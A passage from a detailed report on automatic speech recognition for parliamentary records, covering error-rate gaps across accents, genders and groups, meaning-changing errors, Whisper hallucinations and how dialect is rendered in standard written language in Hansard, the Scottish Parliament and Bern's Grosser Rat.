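| Native speakers over 65 | 24% | 40% |
| Native children | 35% | 43% |
| Non-native children | 55% | 62% |
| Non-native adults | 57% | 61% |

On the read speech, the non-native groups had an average error rate of 56% and the native groups 26%, a gap of 30 points and a ratio of 2.1. Adult learners at the lowest and highest of three levels of proficiency in Dutch had the same rate, 57%. Feng and colleagues suggest that courses at these levels concentrate on vocabulary and grammar, so learners' accents change little. A member who has learned the chamber's language well may therefore still get a poor draft.

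Region mattered most among older people. When over-65s read aloud, the error rate was 17% for those from the north of the Netherlands and 36% for those from the south, where people pronounce the Dutch *g* differently. Error rates for teenagers from different Dutch regions were within about 6 percentage points of each other, probably because younger people have weaker regional accents. Many members of parliament are closer in age to the over-65s than to the teenagers. Flemish teenagers, whose Belgian variety of Dutch was missing from the training data, had an error rate of 41%.

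Whisper's far larger training set didn't remove these differences. Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025), in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, tested an earlier large version on the same collection. Before any further training, its error rate was 42% for non-native adults, 13 points higher than the 29% for native speakers over 65. *kNN For Whisper And Its Effect On Bias And Speaker Adaptation* (2024) used the newer large-v3 and still found lower error rates for speakers from the Netherlands than for Belgians. Teenagers and people in their seventies had the highest error rates of any age group.

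English has a similar gap. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), error rates were significantly lower for Americans reading aloud than for any non-native group, though the comparison included only four Americans.

### Women and men

The studies disagree on whether women or men have higher error rates. In Tatman's 2017 test of YouTube's English captions, the error rate was 51% for women and 37% for men. Feng and colleagues found the reverse for Dutch read speech, with rates of 35% for women and 37% for men.

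The closest evidence to parliamentary speech is also Dutch. Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard*, ran five sizes of Whisper on nearly 37 hours of public broadcasting. On political and news programmes, all five had higher error rates for men than for women. The difference was statistically significant for three of them, but not for the most accurate, which had error rates of 20% for men and 16% for women. On comedy, children's programmes and informal talk shows, the same model had a higher error rate for women (36%) than for men (31%), but this difference wasn't significant either.

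The gap between women's and men's error rates can also vary between sets of recordings, even with the same system. In their 2026 comparison of three generations of recogniser, Ginjala and colleagues tested nine systems on two collections of English recordings. In the first, where volunteers read sentences aloud, every system had nearly equal error rates for women and men. In the second, where Americans recorded identical prompts on their phones, every system had a higher error rate for men. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, one of the newest systems, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had error rates of 7% for men and 3% for women in this second collection.

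Nobody has a good explanation for the gender gaps in error rates. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (2024) found that, across several languages, neither the acoustic features of the voices nor the words people used could explain them. Brazil's Chamber may be right that women's speeches produce worse drafts there, but research elsewhere doesn't establish this, so the Chamber would have to measure it in its own recordings.

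### Are the gaps closing?

Ginjala and colleagues' second collection allows the best comparison between groups because the wording was the same for everyone. These are five of the nine systems, ordered from least to most accurate overall.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 (no language model) | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
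| Granite-Speech 8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Error rates have fallen steeply for both black and white speakers, and every later system has a smaller gap in percentage points than Wav2Vec2. The ratio between the two groups' error rates shows no such trend. It is highest for Qwen3, the most accurate system, because its error rate fell proportionally more for white speakers. Whisper large-v3 has nearly equal error rates for the two groups, partly because it did rather badly with white speakers, whose error rate was almost three times that of Asian Americans. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine systems.

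At 150 words a minute, Whisper would make about 15 errors in a minute of a black member's speech and 14 in a white member's, while Qwen3 would make 13 and 4. It would be odd for a parliament to reject Qwen3 in the name of equality, because it gives both members a better draft. But if editors then caught nine in ten of Qwen3's errors for both members, about 1.3 errors a minute would remain in the black member's published speech and 0.4 in the white member's, still a ratio of about three. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and a relative measure, which seems right.

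The pattern for accents is different. Ginjala and colleagues' first collection has recordings of people with six kinds of English accent. Qwen3's error rate was 8% for Indian accents and 6% for US accents. Whisper large-v3, the version that Brazil's Chamber now uses for Portuguese, had rates of 19% and 7.5%. It did worse with Indian accents than the small Whisper model, which is a sixth of its size, so the newest version of a system isn't necessarily the best for every accent. Half of large-v3's errors with Indian accents were extra words, many of them in repeated phrases.

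In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. For each set, they measured the gap in error rates between a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) and the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap over the period ranged from 9 points between southern British and Irish English to 26 points between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English.

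The gap declined significantly in only two of the eight sets. One was the British and Irish set, but the gap there widened again in the latest releases, and for the last system tested it was back at the average of about 9 points. This is a concern for the assemblies in Dublin and Belfast.

This does not prove that nothing has improved. With only sixteen systems, a statistical test could miss a modest decline. Metzger and colleagues always chose the worst-served accent, so their figures are larger than a typical gap would be. The series also mixes systems built for different purposes. The largest setback, 65 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, came between a version of Whisper and a Meta system designed to cover more than a thousand languages, and nobody had to switch from one to the other. Still, speakers of standard accents had smaller setbacks on average in all eight sets,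 so when a parliament changes its recogniser, members with other accents are at greater risk.

### Where the gaps come from

The usual explanation is training data, and it is well supported. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections for training language models. Common quality filters also remove it more often than they remove mainstream American English.

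Speech collections have the same imbalance. VoxPopuli, a large collection of recordings from the European Parliament, has about 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, of which Metzger and colleagues count only 29 hours as English with other European accents. Developers often miss the consequences. In the technical reports for the systems that Metzger and colleagues studied, only 12 of 61 evaluations considered accents.

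Balancing the training data doesn't always make a recogniser equally accurate for all groups. Mojarad and Tang mention an Irish-language recogniser whose accuracy differed between dialects even though its developers had balanced its training data across them. Some features of speech may be harder to recognise than others.

Mojarad and Tang tried to separate the effects of sound and grammar. They ran five recognisers of several designs on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers of African American English and looked at two common features. The sound feature is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes", and the grammar feature is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy".

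The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than the missing consonant did. Dropping a consonant mostly affected whether the recogniser got that word right. When both features occurred together, their effects seemed to add up but not amplify each other. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors that came with each feature didn't consistently shrink.

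This qualifies the conclusion that Koenecke and colleagues reached in 2020. They were right that sound alone can produce a gap, since they found one even when speakers said identical phrases. But their finding about language models was an average over everything people said, which hid some very improbable sentences. They noticed this themselves, reporting that GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". Martin and Tang (2020) argued that developers had to deal with grammar as well. They studied the habitual "be", which marks something that happens regularly, and showed how a recogniser might turn "be comin'" into "became". In a parliament, two members who grew up in the same place and share its accent may therefore have quite different error rates if only one of them uses local grammar.

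The design of the recogniser also matters. The newest systems compress a recording before passing it to their language model, some much more than others. In Ginjala and colleagues' test, the error rate for the worst-served accent was 1.8 times that for the best-served accent with Qwen3, which compresses little, and 3.3 times with a Granite model of similar size, which compresses heavily. Compression may discard the fine details that distinguish one accent's vowels from another's. But the two systems also had different training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

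Recording quality and reference transcripts can account for part of a measured gap, as with the loudness of the Spanish recordings. One of Feng's co-authors noticed that transcribers had tidied up children's mistakes but written down non-native adults' false starts word for word. If that was general practice, the adults' error rates look too high compared with the children's. Anyone who prepares reference transcripts for a parliament should apply the same rules to every speaker.

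### Would the gaps be smaller in a chamber?

None of these studies took place in a parliament. One good reason to expect smaller gaps there is that members usually speak into similar microphones at a similar distance. When Ginjala and colleagues added a moderate level of background noise to clean recordings, Qwen3's error rate for Indian accents rose from 8% to 11%, while its rate for Canadian accents didn't rise. The ratio of error rates between the worst- and best-served accents went from 1.8 to 3.0. Good sound should therefore help the worst-served speakers most.

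Members also prepare many of their speeches, which may narrow the gaps between groups. Feng and colleagues' recogniser had an error rate of about 5.5% for both women and men on broadcast news, but 18% for women and 23% for men on telephone conversations. Formal delivery may also make voices more alike. *MoRoVoc* (2025) reports that software for guessing speakers' ages from Romanian-language speech was right only half the time, and attributes this to the standard style of parliamentary speaking.

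Few other users of speech recognition have as much information about their speakers as a parliament does. It has its members' names and constituencies, hours of recordings of most of them, and often their scripts.

Feng and colleagues' Dutch results weaken the argument from preparation, however. Reading aloud lowered the error rate for everyone, but more for native speakers. Non-native speakers' error rate was 30 percentage points higher than native speakers' (2.1 times as high) when people read aloud, and 22 points higher (1.5 times as high) when they talked to a machine. A non-native member would probably get a more accurate draft of a prepared speech than of an improvised one, but the gap with native colleagues' drafts would be wider.

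People still have regional accents when they speak formally. The software in *MoRoVoc* could usually tell Romanian and Moldovan speakers apart, mistaking Romanians for Moldovans 12% of the time and Moldovans for Romanians 9% of the time. This shows that the accents were still present, unless the software was picking up differences between the recordings.

Members do not read every speech from a script. *Umm... With Transformers?* (2026) reports 3.5 hesitations, such as "um", per minute in the Polish parliament, 2.9 in the Czech, 1.8 in the Croatian and 1.4 in the Serbian. Men hesitated about half as often as women in Croatia and Serbia, while Poland and Czechia had no clear gender difference. If a recogniser makes more errors around hesitations, its error rates could differ by gender in some parliaments but not in others.

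The effect of interruptions is harder to assess, because researchers usually leave them out. Koenecke and colleagues removed every stretch where two people talked at once. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), which studies young British men of Anglo and Punjabi backgrounds, also uses recordings of one person at a time, because recognisers are known to perform worse with several speakers. A member who is often heckled, or who often intervenes from a distance, would have a higher error rate than any of these tests predict. If members of some groups are heckled more than others, this alone would create a gap in error rates between groups.

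Long pauses can also raise error rates, but not for every group. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted long silences into their recordings, Whisper large-v3's error rate rose from 8% to 30% for speakers from England but fell from 19% to 14.5% for speakers with Indian accents. Someone who tests a system on clean, continuous speech could therefore misjudge which group is most at risk of errors.

Local names are another difficulty. The systems in the 2020 study regularly turned "Humboldt" into "humble", but names were so rare in the interviews that leaving them out made no real difference to the results. Local names come up constantly in a debate about a bypass or a hospital closure. The members who use them most tend to represent the place and may well have its accent, so the same speeches can combine pronunciation and words that are both unfamiliar to the system.

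Committee witnesses have few of the advantages that members have, and they answer questions they haven't seen in advance. They also come from a wider range of backgrounds, and some speak the parliament's language as a second language. If a parliament can measure error rates in only one place, committee evidence is where it would be most likely to find large gaps between groups. Recordings from Norway's parliament, covered in a later section, allow a more direct look at dialect among members.

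## Which errors change what a speaker is recorded as saying?

The most damaging errors leave a readable sentence with a different meaning. The draft may omit a "not", contain the wrong number, or put a remark under another member's name. Word error rate doesn't distinguish these from a missing "um", so two groups of speakers can have similar error rates even when the drafts misrepresent one group more seriously.

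### Southern and Yorkshire accents in police interviews

Courts in England and Wales often use a transcript of a suspect's police interview instead of the recording. In *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews*, Harrington (2023) tested whether software could write the first draft. Harrington took eight short utterances from each of four young men who played a suspected drug trafficker in mock interviews. Two had a standard southern British accent and two were from West Yorkshire. Commercial systems from Amazon, Google and Rev transcribed each utterance twice, once in studio quality and once with added background noise.

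Amazon's system was the most accurate. Its error rates on the studio recordings were 14% for the southern speakers and 19% for the Yorkshire speakers, and noise raised them to 15% and 26%. Google's error rate was above 30% in every condition. Across the three systems, accent did not significantly predict the error rate (p = 0.26), but with only two speakers for each accent, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The Yorkshire speaker who was easier to transcribe had about the same error rate as the southern speaker who was harder to transcribe.

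The accents differed more clearly in the kinds of error. These are Harrington's counts, added up across the three systems and both sound qualities.

| | Southern | West Yorkshire |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 244 | 191 |
| Wrong words | 158 | 288 |
| Extra words | 3 | 20 |
| All errors | 405 | 499 |

The Yorkshire speakers' transcripts had 23% more errors in total but 82% more wrong words. On the studio recordings, Google's system made fewer errors for the Yorkshire speakers (85) than for the southern speakers (93), but more of the Yorkshire errors were wrong words (42, compared with 36). Judged by error rate alone, Google's system would seem to work slightly better for the Yorkshire speakers.

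The errors in the Yorkshire speakers' transcripts also mattered more. On the studio recordings, most of them replaced words that carry the content, while most errors in the southern speakers' transcripts replaced small grammatical words. Amazon's system got 6 content words wrong for the southern speakers and 16 for the Yorkshire speakers. With noise, the numbers were 5 and 29.

Differences in vowels cause many of these errors. In West Yorkshire, "muddy" has the vowel of "put", and Amazon's system transcribed it as "moody". Rev's system turned "bus" into "books", and Amazon's turned "staff" into "stuff". A Yorkshire MP might well use the same vowels in a speech about bus services or hospital staff.

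Harrington considers wrong words more dangerous than missing ones, because false information can do more harm than incomplete information. A wrong word may also lead the person checking the draft to "hear" it in the recording. On this view, the Yorkshire speakers had the more damaging errors.

Most of Amazon's wrong content words, however, were easy to notice. One speaker's "cut and chop with staff" became "cutting chocolate stuff", an obvious error. Small changes were harder to spot, such as when a southern speaker's "I might have known them" became "I might have known him". Harrington concluded that Amazon's drafts could be good enough for a person to correct. The study therefore supports the claim that error rates can hide differences between accents more strongly than the claim that Yorkshire speakers would be worse off after editing.

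Missing words can also do serious harm. A southern speaker said "I can't really remember their surnames but I might have known them". Google's system transcribed this as "I can't remember this sentence", leaving out the suspect's admission that he might have known these people.

### Six errors in a parliamentary record

The invented examples below show six ways a draft can misrepresent a member. The last column gives the number of errors each example counts for in the word error rate.

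| Error | What the member said | What the draft has | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost "not" | We will not close the hospital | We will close the hospital | 1 |
| Wrong number | Repairs cost fifteen million pounds | Repairs cost fifty million pounds | 1 |
| Wrong name | The contract went to Moran | The contract went to Morgan | 1 |
| Deleted clause | I support the bill if the minister drops clause four | I support the bill | 6 |
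| Wrong speaker | The money was wasted (an opposition member) | The money was wasted (under the minister's name) | 0 |
| Second language | Je ne peux pas appuyer cette motion | I cannot support this motion | 6 |

Losing a negative can reverse what a speaker is recorded as saying. Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)*, to a House of Lords committee, gives the example of "I did not do it" becoming "I did do it", which turns a denial into a confession. A system can also mistake a negative for another word. One system transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", and only 40% of the people who checked that transcript in an experiment corrected the error.

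Errors in numbers and names can change what a speaker is recorded as saying. The wrong number or name usually fits the sentence as well as the right one, so an editor can't find the error by reading the text alone. A debate about a budget or a public inquiry contains many numbers and names. Harrington's 2023 study can't show how often these errors happen, because it left out almost all names to avoid inflating the error rates.

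In the table, deleting a clause has made the member's conditional support unconditional. Software can also turn an abandoned phrase into a statement. In Harrington's evidence, a speaker said "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", which the system rendered as "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." A minister who began "We will cut", stopped, and continued "we will protect the budget" might appear to have promised both.

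When a record attributes a remark to the wrong speaker, one member loses it and another gains it. The IPU says identifying speakers is often the most complex technical hurdle for parliaments. The word error rate compares only the words, so it can be zero even when the speaker is wrong. A parliament would have to count wrongly attributed words separately.

Errors in transcribing interruptions can change what a speaker appears to have said. Harrington has seen systems leave out overlapping speech, and sometimes the remarks next to it, even when a person could easily hear them. If a member's intervention is missing but the minister's "Yes" remains, the minister may appear to have agreed with the previous speaker. The IPU suggests having software separate the voices and staff name each speaker. Staff can then correct a wrong name, but they still have to listen for a second voice that the software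 missed.

The English sentence in the table is a fair translation of the French one, but the word error rate is 86% because only "motion" matches. The draft preserves the member's position but wrongly shows the member speaking English. In a bilingual parliament, the choice of language may be a political statement. If the software drops the French passage altogether, the remaining English may read so smoothly that the editor has no sign anything is missing.

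### Text that nobody spoke

Hallucinations can be harder to recognise than misheard words because they may "seem correct", as Canada's House of Commons warned. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked for hallucinations in transcripts of 13,140 short recordings of 437 people, who told stories, described pictures or talked about their lives. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

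The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text, or hallucination, often changes from one run to the next, so they looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed and contained extra words, then checked these by hand. They found hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because this method misses invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

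The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, and invented names, relationships or illnesses in 13%. In 8%, there was text that seemed to come from a broadcaster or a website, such as thanks to viewers. When one person said a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added sentences about a "terror knife" and a man who killed people. The rest of a hallucinated transcript was often very accurate, which could make an editor more likely to trust the invented part.

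The recordings averaged ten seconds, so an hour of speech would contain about five hallucinations at a rate of 1.4%. This estimate is too high for later versions of Whisper. When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, after an update, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced hallucinations.

In the original test, Whisper hallucinated in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. The gap was slightly wider, at 1.8% and 1.1%, when the researchers compared people of similar age, gender, race and education. Pauses are a likely cause, since on average 41% of a recording by someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. But pauses can't be the whole explanation, because they made up 29% of the time in recordings with hallucinations and 26% in those without.

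Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very old people, non-native speakers and people with other speech impairments could face the same problem, though they didn't test this. In a parliament, the problem might affect a member who has returned to work after a stroke, or a witness searching for words in a second language.

Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable hallucinations on the same 187 recordings. This suggests that a parliament could reduce the problem by choosing another system. But the researchers had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the result doesn't show that the other systems never hallucinate.

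Switching systems wouldn't remove the disadvantage for people with aphasia either. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared Whisper with the same five companies' systems, using transcripts from October 2023. All six had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for those without. Rev AI's system was the most accurate, with rates of 12% with aphasia and 6% without, and Microsoft's was the least accurate, with 17% and 9%.

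Whisper also sometimes wrote in another language when the researchers had set it to English. One such passage correctly transcribed a speaker's Ukrainian. Another was invented text in Chinese that repeated itself and ended by thanking people for watching. An editor who automatically deleted foreign text would remove real speech along with the invented text.

### Can developers stop the inventions?

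Deleting phrases that a recogniser is known to wrongly insert is a simple remedy, but it is risky in a parliament because members may really say them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* summarises earlier research which found that the text Whisper wrongly inserted included repeated acknowledgements and markers for applause. Both would look natural in a draft of a debate.

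Developers can also train the recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking, but it may then miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included recordings without speech. It produced text for only 9% of clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for Whisper large-v3. But it correctly transcribed only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. It also produced no text for 58% of clips in which a word or sound was repeated. Such a system could leave a member's "No, no, no" out of the draft.

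In a solution published in September 2026, Zolkepli compiled a list of phrases that Whisper tends to invent and generated 22,845 training clips of a synthetic voice saying them. The model also trained on noise, music and silence, paired with empty transcripts, so that it could learn to write "thank you for watching" only when somebody says it.

The best version wrote words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), down from 62%. It also recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, up from 70%. On real recordings without voices, it still wrote words 48% of the time, compared with almost every time for the original.

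Accuracy in other languages fell. The English word error rate rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, but the average character error rate across 58 languages, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, rose by about 30%. All 66 versions that Zolkepli trained did worse than the original on this multilingual test. If a bilingual parliament tested such a model only in its main language, it could reduce hallucinations without noticing that members who use the other language were getting worse drafts.

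In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reduced hallucinations without retraining the model. They identified patterns in Whisper's encoder that accompany hallucination and adjusted them while the system was running. For large-v3, the hallucination rate on recordings without speech fell from 87% to 27%, but accuracy on real speech also fell slightly. A parliament would still need to check which speakers were transcribed less accurately as a result.

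### Scoring the meaning instead of the words

Mei and colleagues recommend reporting several measures alongside the word error rate. One is the share of transcripts that contain hallucinations. Another, which they present as a measure of meaning, is "word information lost":

word information lost = 1 − (H / N) × (H / P)

H is the number of correct words, N the number of words in the reference and P the number in the draft. For the sentence about the hospital, H is 5, N is 6 and P is 5, so the result is 1 − (5/6) × (5/5), or 17%. The word error rate is also 17%, and both measures count "not" as one word among six.

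Other measures use a language model to convert each sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. They then compare the directions of the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. This approach can match words with similar meanings, such as "purchase" and "buy", which a word count can't. But a promise to close a hospital and a promise not to close it may still get a high score, because they are about the same subject and share almost all their words.

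People can judge directly whether a draft preserves a speaker's meaning. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on children's radio stories from Bavaria. Its word error rate, measured against Standard German transcripts, was 31% for stories in dialect and 9% for stories in Standard German. Native German speakers rated how well the drafts of 612 dialect sentences preserved the meaning, and the average was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

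The correlation between these ratings and the word error rate was −0.57. Sentences with fewer errors usually preserved the meaning better, but there were many exceptions. Some of the words counted as errors were acceptable German. For example, Whisper often kept the "the" that the dialects put before a person's name, which is also normal in informal German. But where a speaker used a dialect word that differs from the standard one, 63% of Whisper's words were real errors.

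*Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (Blaschke, Winkler and Plank, 2025) tested how well software could identify what a speaker wanted from a virtual assistant, such as a reminder to call Stephanie on Tuesday. One person who speaks both Standard German and Bavarian recorded the requests in each. With Standard German, the software did about equally well from the recordings and from machine transcripts of them. With Bavarian, it did much better from the recordings, which suggests that the transcripts had lost some of the meaning. A transcript could contain "Stephanie" and "Tuesday" without making clear what the assistant was supposed to do.

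These were short commands from a single speaker, so the size of the difference may not carry over to debates. But a loss of meaning would be easy to miss in an official record. If a draft keeps "hospital" and "closure" but loses the member's position, a search will still find the speech, and the draft will pass a keyword test.

Harrington proposes calculating the word error rate for a large set of recordings and having people examine the errors in a smaller sample. This seems the most practical approach for a parliament, since no automatic measure described here would reliably detect a missing "not".

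### What errors do to a speaker's reputation

Errors can harm a speaker even when the audience can hear what the person said. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 people in the United States one-minute extracts from talks by South Asian men about starting businesses. The researchers used AI-generated voices to give each speaker an Indian accent in one version and an American accent in another, without changing his appearance or words.

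Each participant watched one talk with accurate subtitles and one with errors. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, whose word error rate on these talks averaged 31%. Participants then rated the speaker and the content on five-point scales.

| | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |
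| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |

Participants thought speakers were less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles contained errors. Kadoma and colleagues had expected errors to lower ratings more for speakers with an Indian accent, but found no significant difference. They caution that the artificial American voices may not have sounded fully American. An earlier study had found that subtitle errors didn't affect opinions of speakers, which Kadoma and colleagues attribute to it controlling less well for differences between the speakers.

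Even if audiences penalise all speakers equally for the same subtitle errors, members with a particular accent would lose more respect if the recogniser makes more errors with that accent.

The experiment is most relevant to live captions of debates. An edited official record should contain far fewer errors than these subtitles did, so the effect on readers may be smaller. But readers don't hear the member's voice, and the parliament presents the text as the member's own words, so they have little reason to blame the software for a muddled sentence.

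## What happens to dialect when the record is written in a standard language?

Parliamentary reporters turned speech into standard written language long before they had machines to help. A speech recognition system that writes dialect in the standard language continues that practice. Whether this harms the speaker depends on what changes. A Scottish member who says "the road needs repaired" loses little if the record has "the road needs to be repaired". An edit is more serious if it changes who did something or how firmly the member made a promise.

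### What editors have done with dialect

Alexander (2023), in *Speech in the British Hansard*, found only two constant features in Hansard's language since 1803: the reports are not verbatim, and they are in formal English. For most of the nineteenth century, Hansard was compiled from newspapers and members' notes, largely in the third person, so dialect was unlikely to be recorded. Parliament's own reporters took over in 1909 and wrote in the first person.

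Alexander prefers "faithful" to "verbatim", because people use "verbatim" for everything from a phonetic transcript to a text polished to a publisher's standard. John Campbell, a parliamentary reporter who later became Lord Chancellor, explained that polishing was necessary because slips and repetitions that listeners hardly notice would "offend and perplex us" in print. Campbell was referring to mistakes, but when a speaker uses dialect, an editor may also take correct local grammar for a mistake.

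A 1992 study by the linguist Stef Slembrouck, which Eagles summarises, found that Hansard's editors removed regional forms, colloquialisms and false starts, and often deleted hedges and other signs of the speaker's attitude. In 2020, editors in the House of Lords told Eagles's group that the record should read as if one person had written it. One peer had complained to an anthropologist that this made debate "homogenous" and smoothed over its "ragged edges".

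Editors seem to have become less strict. A subeditor told Eagles that they no longer remove nearly all contractions, such as "don't". *Salient differences between Australian oral parliamentary discourse and its official written records* found that Australia's Hansard was denser and less informal than the speeches, but that the differences had shrunk over time.

Individual dialect words have often survived. According to The Courier, a Dundee newspaper, members have used Scots words in the Commons on hundreds of occasions. Donald Dewar, a former Scottish Secretary, said "peelie-wally" (pale or ill-looking) in a debate in 1995. Hansard's writers generally need someone to explain such words, according to the Scots Language Centre's *Hansard Highlights*. A reporter who hears an unfamiliar word can ask the member about it, but a recogniser can't.

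### Scots in the Scottish Parliament

The Scottish Parliament has a written policy on languages in its Official Report. Reporters put members' Scots in the body of the text. Gaelic appears in full, followed by the English interpretation. For other languages, including British Sign Language, the report normally includes only the English interpretation.

Scots therefore appears without a translation. When members debated an Open University course on the language in December 2024, the video's page, the Scottish Parliament's *The Open University Supports the Scots Language* (2024), directed viewers to an online Scots dictionary. The reporters have the expertise to record Scots, as their office regularly works in English, Scots and Gaelic, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Scots Language Awards 2019* (2019), which is written in Scots.

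Spelling is difficult because Scots has no agreed written standard. According to a note to Aitken's *New Scots the problems* (1980), Alasdair Allan, who argued for official recognition of Scots in the Parliament's early years, kept running into this "brick wall". The Official Report's house style guide, *General Style* (2021), sets the spelling of some common words. Reporters write "stushie" (a row) rather than "stooshie", and the guide also lists "buroo" (the dole) and "ca cannie" (go carefully).

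The guide is stricter about grammar. It marks "it rose quicker" as wrong and "it rose more quickly" as right, although adverbs without *-ly* are normal in Scots and in many English dialects. It allows contractions only in quotations and some question tags.

Many Scottish people mix Scots and English in one sentence, so editors have to decide which language a phrase belongs to. The policy protects "needs repaired" if they treat it as Scots, but they may correct it if they treat it as English. A member who uses a recognisable Scots word in standard English will probably see it in print, while a member whose Scots shows mainly in grammar may have it corrected.

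### Speaking Bernese, writing Standard German

In German-speaking Switzerland, people of all backgrounds speak dialect in daily life and write Standard German. Seventeen cantons have German as their only official language. Shafer and Berthele (2025) report in *«Verhandlungssprache ist Deutsch, in der Regel Schweizer Mundart»* that nine of their parliaments debate in dialect and seven in Standard German, while Lucerne's uses both.

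The canton of Bern is bilingual. Members of its parliament, the Grosser Rat, may speak French, Standard German or Swiss German dialect, and interpreters are provided. Most German speakers choose dialect. The standing orders require a complete word-for-word record, but the record of a dialect speech is in Standard German, so it is a close translation.

In *Für effiziente und verständliche Beratungen im Grossen Rat*, Amstutz and Muntwyler (2014) described how members write their speeches in Standard German and deliver them in dialect, after which staff translate them back into Standard German. The two Green members called this archaic and inefficient, and wanted debates to be mainly in Standard German and French. The parliament's bureau recommended rejecting their motion.

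Members who speak dialect from a Standard German script produce what linguists call *Grossratsdeutsch*, roughly "parliament German", which has dialect sounds but largely the vocabulary and sentence structure of written German. This speech should be easier to transcribe into Standard German than a spontaneous reply, which is likely to contain more dialect words and grammar.

### Correcting a draft with the official record

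Timmel, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)*, turned 801 hours of Bernese debates into a collection of recordings and matching Standard German text. They wanted material for training speech recognisers, and were not producing the parliament's official record. Their method had four steps:

1. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the recordings directly into Standard German.
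2. For each piece of the draft, software searched the official record for the passage closest in meaning. The passages were up to 600 characters long and overlapped, so that a sentence cut off in one would be complete in another.
3. GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, received the draft and the passage. It corrected the draft, with instructions to stay as close to it as possible.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the result, and the researchers discarded pieces with poor grades or low confidence scores from Whisper.

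GPT-4o's instructions also included rules about Bernese. One corrected an error with the dialect word *mier*, which means "we". Whisper wrote it as *mir*, which in Standard German means "me" or "to me". Without the correction, a member speaking for a whole party might seem to be speaking personally.

The researchers tested the method on 50 minutes of hand-transcribed speech. The word error rate fell from 15.7% to 11.1%. At 150 words a minute, that is a drop from about 24 errors a minute to 17. GPT-4o accounts for only part of the drop, because the better result also used settings that made Whisper consider more possible transcriptions. The test recordings contained a total of 72 names of people, places and parties and references to laws. Whisper got 52 of them right, and all 72 were right after GPT-4o's corrections.

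Some of the remaining errors may be acceptable translations, as with the Bavarian radio stories. Timmel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that names account for most of the errors that now make Whisper's Swiss German transcripts hard to understand.

They give one sentence as an example, apparently about people returning to their cars after a meal.

| Version | German | English |
|---|---|---|
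| What the speaker said | dass ehr au verdaut händ, wenn ehr näbem outo send | that you have also digested when you are next to the car |
| Whisper's draft | dass er auch verdauert hat, wenn er neben dem Auto sitzt | that he has also (not a real word) when he sits next to the car |
| GPT-4o's correction | dass Sie auch verdaut haben, wenn Sie neben dem Auto sind | that you have also digested when you are next to the car |

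The dialect word *ehr* is a plural "you", but it sounds like the Standard German *er*, "he". Whisper transcribed it as "he" and used the matching verb forms, so the draft is about one man instead of the people in the room. Its grammar is correct apart from the invented word *verdauert*.

GPT-4o could correct this because the official record's passage used *Sie*, the formal "you", and *verdaut*, "digested". In that passage, the people "arrive" at the car and have also sobered up a little. GPT-4o took the pronoun and the verb from the record but kept "next to the car" from the draft, so its sentence is closer to the speech than the official record is. The tone changed slightly because a Swiss speaker can address a whole room as *ehr*, but Standard German requires a choice between the familiar *ihr* and the formal *Sie*.

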